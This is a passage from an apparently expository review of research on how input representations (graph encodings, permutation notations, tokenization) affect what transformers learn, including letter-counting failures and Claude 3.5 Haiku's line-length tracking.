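The models found paths they had never seen in full. Accuracy reached 100% in some settings and was far above chance in others. On the largest graph, a random guess would be right once in 10,000 attempts. When graphs were given in the prompt, the same researchers again found only chance accuracy, even on tiny graphs.

One possible explanation was that the cheat is harder to learn when the edges are in the weights, so supervision on the later nodes keeps helping the model learn the first step. If so, the model should learn the path from the goal backwards, but its accuracy on the nodes improved in no particular order. Models trained on the first step alone, with no supervision on the rest of the path, also still got it right on unseen arms.

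This is surprising if the network stores edges in a lookup table, where each node has an arbitrary embedding φ and a weight matrix *W* records which nodes are connected. The score for *v* as a neighbour of *u* is φ(*u*)<sup>T</sup>*W*φ(*v*), which is high only if the training data contain that edge. To get from the goal to the first step, the model would have to apply the table several times in a row, which models fail to learn when the graph is in the prompt.

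Noroozizadeh and colleagues propose that the embeddings come to reflect the shape of the graph. In the simplest version, the score is φ(*u*) · φ(*v*), which is high for nodes that are close in the graph even if no edge connects them. If all the nodes on an arm have similar embeddings, the model can find the first step with one comparison of the goal with each neighbour of the start, instead of a chain of up to ten lookups.

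The trained embeddings had this structure, with the end of each arm more similar to the first node of its own arm than to those of other arms. The same pattern appeared in models trained only on single edges, so it doesn't depend on training to find paths. Models with frozen embeddings failed to learn the first step. This also supports the proposal, though freezing the embeddings removes much of what the network can adjust.

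It is less clear why the geometry forms. In small networks with wide embeddings, a lookup table fitted all the edges after two training steps, while the geometry took about a hundred. The geometry also appeared when the network had ample room for a table. In a simpler two-layer model, the researchers found that it forms because training tends to favour the broadest patterns of connection in the graph, but they haven't shown that the same explanation holds for transformers.

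A graph memorised in the weights differs from graphs given in the prompt in more than where the edges are stored. Node 7 is always the same node, so its embedding can record its position in the graph. This is impossible when the names change with every graph. The task is also narrower, because the model learns to find new paths in one graph and doesn't need a rule for new ones.

### Edges, neighbours and eigenvectors

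In the simplest case, the geometric embeddings correspond to eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every edge. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every node, and those with the smallest eigenvalues change little between neighbouring nodes. In a path-star graph with *D* arms, the *D* − 1 eigenvectors with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues together place all the nodes of an arm in the same direction from the start. A model that received these numbers as input could choose the first step by picking the neighbour that lies in the same direction as the goal.

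*Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) compares this spectral encoding with an edge list, which has one token per edge, and with adjacency rows, which give the transformer one vector per node. In a graph with *n* nodes, each vector has *n* entries, with a 1 for each neighbour of the node and a 0 for every other node. Attention compares every pair of tokens, and the number of edges in a dense graph grows with *n*², so the number of comparisons grows with *n*⁴ for an edge list but only with *n*² for adjacency rows.

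Adjacency rows make local properties easy to compute. For instance, a node's number of neighbours is the sum of its row. The first few eigenvectors don't always capture this number. In a graph of many separate three-node chains, each of these eigenvectors can have the same value at all three nodes of a chain, although the middle node has two neighbours and the others have one. But the eigenvalues make it easy to check whether a graph is connected, because the second smallest is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. With adjacency rows, a transformer has to combine information from many nodes to determine this.

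Yehudai and colleagues prove how large a transformer must be to do this kind of combining. One task is to detect whether a directed graph contains two nodes with edges in both directions between them. With adjacency rows as input, the product of width, numerical precision, attention heads and layers must grow at least in proportion to *n*, because the relevant entries are in different rows and narrow vectors can't pass on enough of each row. If no node has more than *d* edges, a single layer of width proportional to *d* log *n* is enough.

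They also prove that a transformer whose width is proportional to *n* can count the walks of length *L* between all pairs of nodes using a number of layers proportional to *L*. This would solve the path-star task, since the right first step is the only neighbour of the start with a walk of the right length to the goal. But the proofs only show that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them, and they allow each feed-forward layer to compute any function of its input. Frydenlund's RASP programs also only show that suitable weights exist, and the models trained in that work failed on a task they could represent.

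Yehudai and colleagues also trained transformers to predict properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The scores measure how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Encoding | Inhibits HIV | Crosses the blood-brain barrier | Binds to the enzyme BACE1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge list | 54.0 | 64.7 | 66.1 |
| Adjacency rows | 61.9 | 67.6 | 68.6 |
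| Laplacian eigenvectors | 68.1 | 55.3 | 63.6 |

Adjacency rows beat edge lists on all three datasets, but only the difference on the first dataset is large compared with the variation across the three random seeds. Eigenvectors were best on the first dataset and worst on the other two, so no encoding was best on all three. Molecules are small and have few bonds per atom, so these results don't test the efficiency advantage on dense graphs.

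### Adjacency lists in language models

A language model reads text, so it can't take a row of the adjacency matrix as a single vector. The closest equivalent is an adjacency list, which names each node followed by its neighbours. Podstawski (2026), in *Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference*, compared adjacency lists with edge lists in three models of three to four billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 1,200 graphs with 20 to 30 nodes, the models estimated twelve properties of new graphs, such as density, number of triangles and diameter. The scores are rank correlations, averaged over the properties, and equal 1 when a model puts the graphs in exactly the right order:

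| Model | Adjacency list, 20–30 nodes | Edge list, 20–30 nodes | Adjacency list, 140–150 nodes | Edge list, 140–150 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.755 | 0.658 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.984 | 0.975 | 0.749 | 0.647 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.847 | 0.596 |

Adjacency lists did better than edge lists in 38 of 39 comparisons, although Podstawski writes that they did better for every model and graph size. The exception is Llama on graphs with 110 to 120 nodes, where edge lists scored 0.845 and adjacency lists 0.819. Podstawski also writes that the lead of adjacency lists grew with graph size, which describes Qwen well. For Phi, however, the lead reached about 0.1 at 50 to 60 nodes and then stayed close to that, and for Llama it went up and down.

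Models that read graphs as edge lists could put unfamiliar graphs in roughly the right order but got the numerical values badly wrong. In one test, models trained on two families of random graphs and then estimated properties of a third. Their estimates explained 70% to 80% of the variation with adjacency lists but only 6% to 26% with edge lists. The rank correlations differed much less, at 0.94 to 0.96 with adjacency lists and 0.88 to 0.91 with edge lists.

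Podstawski suggests that adjacency lists help because they put each node's neighbours next to each other, so attention can collect them over a shorter distance. The results for individual properties fit this explanation, although they come only from adjacency lists. On a set of protein graphs, the models estimated the largest number of neighbours any node has almost perfectly. They did less well on diameter, which depends on paths through the whole graph, and failed on the chromatic number, the fewest colours needed to give connected nodes different colours.

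Without fine-tuning, the advantage of adjacency lists was smaller and less consistent. In *Graph Property Inference in Small Language Models*, Podstawski (2026) prompted the same three models for a direct answer, for step-by-step reasoning, and for several sampled answers that were then averaged. Adjacency lists gave better rank correlations in all nine comparisons, but no correlation exceeded 0.31. Relative to the natural spread of each property, errors were larger with adjacency lists in two of the nine cases (Llama with averaged answers and Phi with step-by-step reasoning). The typical error exceeded the spread in every setting, so neither format made the estimates usable.

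These advantages may not carry over to finding paths. In the path-star task, edges point away from the start, and every node except the start has at most one outgoing edge. An adjacency list of outgoing edges would group the three edges that leave the start, node 4, but the edges 8 2 and 2 7 could still be far apart and in either order. The model would still have to piece the arm together to choose its first step.

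## The same permutation in different notations

The comparisons between edge lists and adjacency lists measured how well models answered, not which algorithm they used. To study the algorithm, researchers have used permutations, which have several exact notations. Each notation specifies the permutation completely but makes different properties easy to read.

### One permutation in six notations

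Kvinge (2026), in *PermuFormer*, uses the example of a permutation of five elements that sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2, and swaps 4 and 5:

| Notation | The permutation | What is easy to read |
|---|---|---|
| One-line | 3 1 2 5 4 | Where each element goes |
| Cycles | (1 3 2)(4 5) | Number of cycles (2) |
| Inversion vector | 1 1 0 1 0 | Number of inversions, as the sum (3) |
| Lehmer code | 2 0 0 1 0 | Number of inversions, as the sum (3) |
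| Reduced word | *s*<sub>2</sub> *s*<sub>1</sub> *s*<sub>4</sub> | Number of inversions, as the number of swaps (3) |
| Pair of tableaux | 1 2 4 / 3 5 and 1 3 4 / 2 5 | Length of the longest increasing subsequence, as the length of the first row (3) |

An inversion is a pair of entries in the wrong order. Here the 3 comes before the 1 and the 2, and the 5 comes before the 4. The inversion vector lists, for each number from 1 to 5, how many larger numbers come before it. The Lehmer code lists, for each position, how many smaller numbers come after it. A reduced word is a shortest list of swaps *s<sub>i</sub>* that produces the permutation, where *s<sub>i</sub>* swaps *i* and *i* + 1.

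The tableaux come from the Robinson–Schensted–Knuth (RSK) algorithm, which inserts 3, 1, 2, 5 and 4 into a table one at a time. A number goes at the end of the first row if it is larger than everything there. Otherwise it replaces the smallest number in the row that is larger than it, and the replaced number is inserted into the next row by the same rule. The second tableau records the order in which the table gained its boxes. One longest increasing subsequence in this example is 1, 2, 5, although in general the numbers need not be adjacent in the permutation.

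The notation also determines how much work an operation takes. To invert a permutation, you can reverse each cycle in cycle notation, reverse a reduced word, or exchange the tableaux in a pair. In one-line notation, you have to find the position of each number. The inversion vector of a permutation is the Lehmer code of its inverse, so inverting a permutation in either notation amounts to converting it to the other. A model trained on inversion could therefore learn a different procedure for each notation.

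### Separate models for each notation

*Permutations as a testbed for studying the effect of input representations*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that the best notation depended on the number of training examples and the architecture. With enough examples, models learned most tasks in any notation, so notation mainly affected how easily they learned. The results don't show whether models trained on different notations learned the same algorithm.

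The notation can also limit how well a transformer generalizes from small examples to larger ones. In *Learning the symmetric group*, Petschack, Garbali and de Gier (2025) trained transformers to convert a list of swaps into one-line notation. Each training example rearranged at most 10 elements. Models given swaps of any two elements reached nearly 100% accuracy on permutations of 25 elements, while models given only swaps of neighbours reached similar accuracy on permutations of 16.

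When permutations were written as swaps of any two elements, the researchers could spread the training examples over the larger set by randomly renaming the elements. With swaps of neighbours, renaming would turn many of them into swaps of distant elements, so the researchers could only slide a block of 10 elements along the 16. Models trained on these sliding blocks did poorly on the full task. Petschack and colleagues suspect that the models learned only the smaller problem and how to locate the block. Mixing several blocks of different lengths, which could overlap, solved this.

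The lists also differ in length. Exchanging 1 and 5 takes one swap in the first notation and seven in the second, and each example contains 24 swaps in the first and 120 in the second. Petschack and colleagues say the two versions should count as different problems, and leave open whether either model found a general algorithm.

Scullen, Kvinge and Jenne (2026), in *Probing the effect of data representation on transformer learning*, trained small transformers on several notations of the same permutations to see whether their mechanisms differed. They compared the models using linear probes, measures of activation similarity, and ablations, which disable an attention head to see what it contributes. Models that computed the length of the longest increasing subsequence converged on similar internal computations across notations. For other statistics the models varied more, and some used algorithms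 specific to their notation.

### One model for all six notations

Kvinge trained PermuFormer, a single decoder-only transformer with 75 million parameters, on all six notations. Its 306 tasks include translating between notations, computing properties and combining permutations of 2 to 11 elements. Early versions did poorly on some properties whose answer is a single token, such as parity (whether the number of inversions is even). Kvinge therefore trained the model to write an intermediate result, called a witness, before many of its answers.

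Linear probes then tested when each property could be read from the activations, from the end of the prompt to the token just before the answer:

| Property | Witness | When probes could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inversions | Reduced word | At the end of the prompt |
| Parity | Number of inversions | Once the model wrote the witness |
| Order (repetitions needed to return to the start) | Cycle lengths | Gradually, and still imperfectly after the witness |
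| Number of cycles | Cycle lengths | At the end of the prompt in cycle notation, much later in the others |
| Longest increasing subsequence | Row lengths of the tableaux | Early for tableaux, later for the others |

The first three rows are averages over the notations, and the last two show how much the notation matters. Kvinge concludes that PermuFormer, like a person, uses whatever information a notation makes easy to get.

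The witnesses explain part of this pattern. In the longest increasing subsequence example, the model has to write the row lengths 3 and 2 before it answers 3. Training makes it produce this same intermediate result in every notation, and the result already contains the answer. The later success of the probes therefore doesn't show that the model arrived at a common procedure by itself.

The contrast between the number of inversions and parity is also weaker than it looks. Kvinge finds it notable that probes recover the number of inversions so much earlier than parity, since parity follows directly from it. But the two scores measure different things. The score for the number of inversions is the share of its variance that the probe explains, so an answer that is off by one lowers the score only slightly, while the same error always gives the wrong parity.

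Each prompt also begins with the size of the permutation, and larger permutations have more inversions, with an average of 5 for five elements and 27.5 for eleven. If the probe data contained all sizes from 2 to 11 equally often, size alone would explain about 85% of the variance in the number of inversions. Size gives no information about parity, because exactly half of the permutations of any size are even.

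Comparisons between notations avoid this problem, since the sizes are the same in each. But a probe can also succeed because the input already contains the answer in a simple form. Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that probes recovered a number's low-order residues as accurately from an untrained encoder, or from the digits alone, as from a trained model. In cycle notation, the number of cycles equals the number of opening brackets. Kvinge reports no tests on an untrained network, so the early success in cycle notation may come from the prompt more than from anything PermuFormer learned.

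### When the activations match across notations

To compare the notations directly, Kvinge wrote the same permutations of nine elements in each one and recorded the activations in the sixth of twelve layers, at the first generated token. Kvinge then used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to measure whether permutations with similar activations in one notation also had similar activations in another. A score of 1 means the two sets of activations match except for rotation and overall scale.

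The scores depended on the task. When the model had to decide whether one permutation comes before another in the Bruhat order, a standard partial ordering of permutations, the activations for every notation were almost perfectly aligned with those for one-line notation. When it multiplied a permutation by a swap of neighbours, all the scores were below 0.5. The notation whose activations were most similar to those for one-line notation also changed from task to task.

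Kvinge conjectures that the model keeps notation-specific features for some tasks and drops them for others, but doesn't explain what decides this. These two tasks differ in the form of their answers. The answer to the Bruhat comparison is yes or no whichever notation the prompt uses, while the product has to be in the same notation as the input. Multiplying the example by *s*<sub>1</sub> on the right swaps the first two entries in one-line notation and gives 1 3 2 5 4. In cycle notation, the same operation takes the 1 out of its cycle and leaves (2 3)(4 5).

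If the near-perfect alignment comes mainly from the form of the answer, it is weak evidence about the algorithm. Activations that mostly separate "yes" from "no" would give high scores even if the model reached the answer differently for each notation. With only 100 examples and 768 dimensions, CKA can also be high for unrelated activations, so the low scores are more informative than the high ones.

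The form of the answer can't fully explain this, though. The length of a longest increasing subsequence is a single number in every notation, but so are other permutation statistics, and Scullen and colleagues found that models computed some of these with notation-specific algorithms. Models may also converge when no notation offers a shortcut. Lehmer code offers one for counting inversions, which takes only a sum in that notation but many comparisons in one-line notation. Convergence without a shortcut would resemble the Collatz results, where models in every base learned the same classes of numbers in the same order because the task depended on the binary ending. Scullen and colleagues present their work as a testbed for studying when models learn the same mechanism, so what separates the two kinds of task remains an open question.

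Kvinge also mapped the activations for 1,000 permutations in two dimensions using UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. This time the task was inversion, chosen because its answer depends on the notation. The map had a few large clusters for one-line notation, seven uniform clusters for Lehmer code, and many fragments for reduced words.

Within each map, neighbouring permutations tended to have similar numbers of inversions and to share other properties, though not parity or order. Kvinge takes this as a sign that local geometry is fairly stable across notations while global geometry varies. But a permutation can have different neighbours in two maps even if both maps group permutations with similar properties. UMAP also distorts large distances, so the number of clusters is weak evidence about the global arrangement.

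Most permutations have several reduced words, and the example can also be written *s*<sub>4</sub> *s*<sub>2</sub> *s*<sub>1</sub>. The software that generated the data always chose one by a fixed procedure that starts from the Lehmer code, so the results for this notation may not hold for reduced words in general.

### How training on many notations affects new tasks

Fine-tuning shows more clearly that the variety of training was useful. One new task concerned patterns of four entries whose relative order is 3, 4, 1, 2. The model had to find the largest difference between the first and last entries of any such pattern, with three possible answers that were about equally common. Kvinge fine-tuned PermuFormer separately in each notation and compared it with the same architecture trained from scratch:

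| Notation | From scratch | Fine-tuned PermuFormer |
|---|---|---|
| One-line | 98.9% | 95.4% |
| Lehmer code | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| Inversion vector | 91.8% | 96.4% |
| Reduced word | 73.3% | 92.7% |
| Tableaux | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Cycles | 55.2% | 85.2% |

Pretraining cut the accuracy gap between the best and worst notations from 44 points to 11. PermuFormer may have learned features that it can use in any notation, or it may just have learned better features for each notation. Kvinge fine-tuned it in each notation separately, so the accuracies can't distinguish these explanations.

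### Moving activations between formats

Inserting activations from one format into another is a stronger test of a shared mechanism. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, did this with three Llama 3 models, using arithmetic problems written as equations, Python code and word problems. For each format, they identified the neurons in the later layers that most affected the answer. The sets of neurons overlapped most when limited to the 50 to 100 most important per layer, and less when they included more.

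Naganna and colleagues then looked for problems that a model solved in one format but not in another. At the last token before the answer, they replaced the shared neurons' activations in the failed run with those from the successful run. This corrected most of the errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats use the same circuit and that failures come from the circuit's state.

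The experiment is good evidence that the formats share a late stage, but not that they share the whole computation. In the largest model, probes could recover the answer at that token starting at about the layer where the interventions began. The transferred activations may therefore have carried the finished answer, which would correct the error however the model had computed that answer in each format. All three formats also used the same number tokens for the operands, so the encoding of the numbers never changed.

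### When a model has to discover the equivalence

In *From Symmetry to Invariance*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested whether small transformers could learn that different notations follow the same rule. They used multiplication in a finite field with eight elements. Each element can be written as three bits, but the bits depend on the choice of basis. Squaring every element of a basis gives another basis with the same multiplication table, so the 168 ordered bases form 56 groups of three, each with a different table. They trained on two bases from each group and tested on the third.

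The model got every product right when it received the operands and an arbitrary label for the group, but only 34% right when nine bits describing the basis replaced the label. That is no better than giving the most common answer for each pair of operands. Accuracy was equally low on the training bases, so the model had failed to learn the task, not just to transfer it. Input length alone also caused problems, since adding nine uninformative zeros to the label reduced average accuracy from 100% to 56%.

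Other training objectives gave more direct evidence about the equivalence. A model trained to name a basis's group learned the training bases perfectly but scored 1.8% on new ones, which is chance. A model that had to judge whether two bases belonged to the same group was right 87% of the time on pairs that included a new basis. Models trained to predict the squared basis got 99.6% of new inputs exactly right.

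Zhang and Zhang used these predictions to generate the other two bases in each group. An ordinary program then picked a standard representative of the three, and a second model multiplied using that representative's label. This system got 99.7% of products right in the new bases. The network had learned to convert one notation into the next, but the researchers supplied the rule for choosing a common one. In a field with 16 elements, the predicted bases were wrong more often, so the system was less reliable.

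## What grouping characters into tokens adds and hides

For ordinary text, the main encoding choice is between single characters and longer tokens, and nearly all language models use longer tokens. Longer tokens shorten the sequence, but they also change what a model has to predict and hide the letters inside each token.

### When token frequencies are enough

*Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran, 2024) studies the benefits of grouping on Markov sources of order *k*, which are random processes in which each symbol depends only on the last *k* symbols. One experiment used a binary source of order 2. Each symbol differed from the one two places earlier with probability 0.8, so stretches like 00110011 were common.

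Transformers that read this source one symbol at a time didn't learn the rule, no matter how many layers or attention heads the researchers tried. They predicted 0 and 1 according to how often each had occurred. Since both symbols are equally common in the long run, this gives a loss of 1 bit per symbol, compared with 0.72 bits for the best possible predictor. When a BPE tokenizer with a vocabulary of ten tokens grouped the symbols first, models with as little as a seventieth of the parameters came close to 0.72 bits.

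The models that used tokens still predicted mostly by frequency. In a test with 20 tokens, the prediction for the next token was nearly the same at most positions, so the model was largely ignoring the context.

A simplified tokenizer that cuts the sequence into blocks of four shows why this can work. The first two symbols of a block are equally likely to be 0 or 1, but each of the last two differs from the symbol two places earlier with probability 0.8. The 16 possible tokens therefore have very different frequencies:

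| Tokens | Frequency of each |
|---|---|
| 0011, 0110, 1001, 1100 | 16% |
| Eight tokens in which only one of the last two symbols switches, such as 0010 | 4% |
| 0000, 0101, 1010, 1111 | 1% |

A model that uses only these token frequencies needs 3.44 bits per token, or 0.86 per symbol. It fails to capture only how a token's first two symbols depend on the previous token. Longer blocks need fewer bits per symbol, 0.79 for blocks of eight and 0.76 for blocks of sixteen. The model uses the same algorithm with or without tokens, but grouping changes the task so that this simple algorithm does well.

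Blocks of sixteen symbols need a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. For a first-order source that switches only once in a thousand symbols, getting within twice the optimal loss would take blocks of 87 symbols and a vocabulary of about 10<sup>26</sup> tokens. Learned vocabularies are much smaller because they contain mainly common strings. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that LZW, a data-compression method, needs only about a million tokens to do equally well on such a source.

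Their guarantee for BPE is weaker and applies only to a modified version. They also construct a training sequence on which ordinary BPE learns a poor vocabulary. The sequence is typical of its source but never contains 0000 or 1111, so the tokenizer later has to split many such runs into single symbols.

A transformer can represent such sources using single symbols, but training failed to find that solution. Rajaraman and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned such sources when given a short context window (the number of preceding tokens a model can use).

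### How much text fits in a context window

In *Effective Context in Transformers*, Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten (2026) leave training aside and ask what the best possible predictor could achieve with a fixed context window. They first consider splitting symbols into smaller units, as when a model reads bytes instead of words.

In their example, a source has four symbols, a, b, c and d, encoded as 00, 01, 10 and 11. A predictor that receives only the last three bits, 101, can't determine where the symbols begin. If the 01 is a b, the next bit starts a new symbol. If the 10 is a c, the final 1 is the first half of another c or a d.

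Suppose the symbols always repeat in the order a, c, d, b. The last symbol is then enough to predict the next one perfectly. In bits, the cycle is 00101101, and 101 occurs twice in it, once before a 1 and once before a 0. A predictor that sees only the last three bits therefore can't determine the next bit after 101, even though its window always contains a complete symbol. A fourth bit would resolve the ambiguity here, but with a noisier source the ambiguity can persist in longer windows.

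Fesharaki and colleagues prove that splitting each symbol into *M* pieces never lowers the optimal loss, even if the window holds *M* times as many pieces. Any extra loss has two parts. One comes from history that has partly slid out of the window, and it disappears once the window covers more symbols than the order of the source. The other comes from not knowing where in a symbol the next piece belongs. In their experiment, the loss with split symbols remained higher after training had levelled off, although the window covered all the relevant history.

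They suggest this as a possible reason that models that read bytes or characters do worse than models with larger tokens and the same window size. The theorem doesn't establish how large the effect is for real text, where spaces and familiar letter patterns often show where a word begins.

Grouping has the opposite effect, because the same number of tokens covers more text. On a binary source of order 12, transformers needed a window of 12 single symbols to reach the optimal loss. With a large enough vocabulary, a window of four tokens came close. (This also confirms that transformers can learn a high-order source from single symbols if the window is short.)

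The proof that grouping helps has to account for greedy segmentation, in which the tokenizer always takes the longest string in its vocabulary that matches the text. With the vocabulary 0, 1, 01 and 010, it cuts 0101110100 into 010, 1, 1, 1, 010 and 0. It produces the token 0 only if the next symbol isn't a 1, since it would otherwise have taken 01. A token therefore carries information about the text after it, and its probability isn't simply the probability of its string.

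To correct for this, Fesharaki and colleagues multiply the string's probability by the chance that the following text doesn't extend the token. They then divide by the same chance for the previous token, because the model's prediction already accounts for the tokenizer having ended that token there. Over a long text, these factors cancel from one token to the next, and the total correction stays below a constant.

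It follows that if every window of *w* tokens covers at least *s* symbols, the best predictor with *w* tokens is at least as good as the best one with *s* single symbols. Real vocabularies also contain single characters, so a few windows cover very little text. A second theorem covers the case where some windows fall short, and its bound adds a term proportional to how often they do. On Wikipedia text, this term was close to zero for windows of 128 tokens and spans of up to about 380 to 640 characters, depending on the tokenizer.

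A comparison of tokenizers must account for how often windows are unusually short, which average token length does not show. Like the proofs about transformers on graphs, these results show that good predictors exist, but not that training finds them.

Models trained on real text also predict a string better when it has its own token, though a perfect model would give the string the same probability either way. BPE adds tokens to its vocabulary one at a time until it reaches a preset size. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) compared strings just before and just after that cutoff. These strings are otherwise similar, so a sudden difference in how well a model predicts them shows the effect of having a token. Having a single token made a string up to 17 times more probable in small models and about 2.7 times more probable in models with 850 million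 parameters.

### How models learn the letters in a token

A model initially has no information about the letters inside a token. In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained small language models on web text, then used a small neural network as a probe to decide from a token's embedding whether the token contained a given letter. Long tokens contain more letters, so they matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

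The probe was right 66.7% of the time for the 12-layer main model and 84.0% for GPT-J, a public model with six billion parameters. For the main model, the probe's accuracy was 80.4% on tokens of up to three letters but 62.3% on tokens of seven or more.

To find out where the information came from, Sato and Sasano changed the training text and compared BPE tokens with whole-word tokens:

| Training text | BPE tokens | Whole-word tokens |
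|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| A fixed random string in place of each original token | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| A new random letter in place of every letter | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The last row is surprising because random letters contain no spelling patterns. With BPE, the information comes from the tokenizer, which applies its merge rules in a fixed order, so the letters at the edge of a token affect where the text is split. For example, if the rule that joins t and h comes early, a token ending in t will rarely stand directly before one beginning with h. The model receives only the sequence of tokens, but which tokens follow which gives some information about their letters. In a test with a simplified tokenizer and random letters, the probe reached 62.4%. It fell to 50.1% when the researchers removed these patterns by randomly replacing the tokens.

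English spelling is another clue to a token's letters. Sato and Sasano cut words into groups of three letters, so "enterprise" became ent, erp, ris and e. The probe was right 80.3% of the time for tokens inside words, but only 50.1% for tokens at the beginning. They attribute the gap to earlier letters limiting which letters can follow, since a word's first token has no earlier letters. This can't be the full explanation, because the first token also limits what comes next, and a model could learn about its letters from that.

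Whole-word tokens provide neither of these clues, yet the probe did better than chance on ordinary text. Words with similar spellings often have related meanings, as with "slip", "slide" and "slope", or similar grammatical roles, as with adverbs ending in -ly. When the probe couldn't rely on letter pairs it had seen in training, its accuracy fell by three to four points. Removing grammatical endings from the training text had about the same effect.

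Larger models may also learn spelling from dictionaries and word lists in their training data. Sato and Sasano couldn't rule out this source even for their own models. Their probes also tested only whether a letter was present, but to count letters, a model must know how often each one occurs.

### Why models miscount letters

Many language models once answered that "strawberry" contains two r's. The usual explanation is that the model receives tokens instead of letters. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) lists the tokens GPT-4o receives as "str", "raw" and "berry", but these spell "strrawberry", with four r's. The first token must be "st" or the second "aw".

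Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 words, and it got 15.25% wrong. After they fine-tuned it on the correct counts for other words, it got 0.74% wrong. The tokenizer was the same, so the tokens hadn't made the task impossible. The same fine-tuning reduced errors on the letter m from 11.8% to 1.6%, although the model had practised only on r. This suggests that it already had much of the necessary information about m and had learned to use it. But errors on the letter a hardly changed, from 13.0% to 12.6%, and the researchers don't explain why.

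Smaller open models also contain information about letter counts that they don't use. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to nine billion parameters. The correct answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3, and each model had to answer in a single forward pass. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always gave the same answer, usually 1.

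Yet probes could read character-level information from the early and middle layers. Datta and colleagues transferred activations between prompts and traced the errors to a few components in the last layers, mostly feed-forward ones, which lowered the score of the correct answer. They describe these components as suppressing an answer that the model has already computed. One could also say that the last layers favour a common answer, such as 1, over weak evidence for a less common one.

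To test the effect of tokenization more directly, Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, gave models random strings of a's and b's, with or without separators between the letters. The separators force the tokenizer to put each letter in its own token, though a space or comma may still share that token. These are the shares of correct counts of the letter a in strings of 30 to 40 letters:

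| Format | GPT-4o mini, direct answer | GPT-4o mini, step by step | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| abba | 6.4% | 2.0% | 50.6% |
| a b b a | 7.5% | 10.9% | 76.1% |
| a, b, b, a | 10.2% | 28.1% | 91.4% |
| "a", "b", "b", "a" | 7.9% | 56.1% | 87.3% |

Separators made little difference to direct answers but helped a lot when the model wrote down a running count. Without separators, all of GPT-4o mini's wrong answers were too low, as expected if it overlooked letters inside tokens. Writing out the steps made the model less accurate on unseparated strings of this length, which contradicts Zhang and colleagues' claim that step-by-step reasoning helped in every case.

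The results also depended on which letter the model had to count. In step-by-step counts with separated letters, GPT-4o mini did better on b than on a, and on z than on e. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the embeddings of rare letters contain less unrelated information than those of common letters such as "a", which is also a word.

Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, object that separators lengthen the input and make it look unlike ordinary text. They instead left the strings unchanged and checked whether errors depended on how the tokenizer had split them. Their benchmark contains strings of 4 to 10 characters, and the seven models they tested had to answer with just a number:

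| Question | Example | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a character occur? | "s" in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| How many different characters are there? | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Where does a character first occur, counting from 0? | "e" in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Where does it last occur? | "n" in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

For the first question, the "strawberry" question, correct answers had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the string (−0.05 on average and 0.01 for GPT-4o). They correlated much more strongly with the number of times the character occurred (−0.31 on average and −0.34 for GPT-4o). The three r's in "strawberry" therefore probably make the question harder, however the tokenizer splits the word.

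Tokens mattered more for finding a character's position. GPT-4o made more errors when the character was inside a long token. Token length had a correlation with accuracy of −0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last, and no other property that Uzan and Pinter measured had a stronger correlation with GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions. Averaged over all models, though, accuracy on first occurrences depended more on how far into the string the character was. Token length had almost no effect on Mistral-7B's accuracy.

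These correlations compare strings that the same tokenizer splits into more or fewer tokens. Most of those tokens presumably still contain several letters, so the correlations don't show that tokenization is irrelevant to counting. The experiment with separators tests what happens when each letter gets its own token. Together, the results suggest that tokens make letters harder to access, but that models also often fail to use the letter information they have or to keep an accurate count.

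*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that leading models correctly answered the plain "strawberry" question by November 2025. Small variations could still mislead them. Gemini, for instance, failed when the word had an extra r and the question included a confusing remark in brackets. The paper also presents examples from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained models on the question itself.

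These are selected failures, so they don't show how often the models made mistakes, and newer models have since replaced those models. The models of late 2026 can write out long calculations before answering, as they did for sums of 100-digit numbers. A model that first spells a word letter by letter no longer has to count letters inside tokens.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of line length

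To predict ordinary text, a model often has to keep track of line length, though it rarely has to count the r's in a word. Many emails, code files and court rulings have a fixed maximum line width. Predicting where a line ends requires the number of characters in the line so far, the maximum width and the length of the next word. If every token were one character, the model could get the first of these by counting tokens, but tokens vary in length, so it has to add up their lengths.

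Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of their prompts, lines can have up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line. It does so in four stages:

1. The embeddings contain information about the length of each token.
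2. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Roughly, they multiply the number of tokens by four, the average token length, and adjust the result if the tokens are longer or shorter than average.
3. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much space remains.
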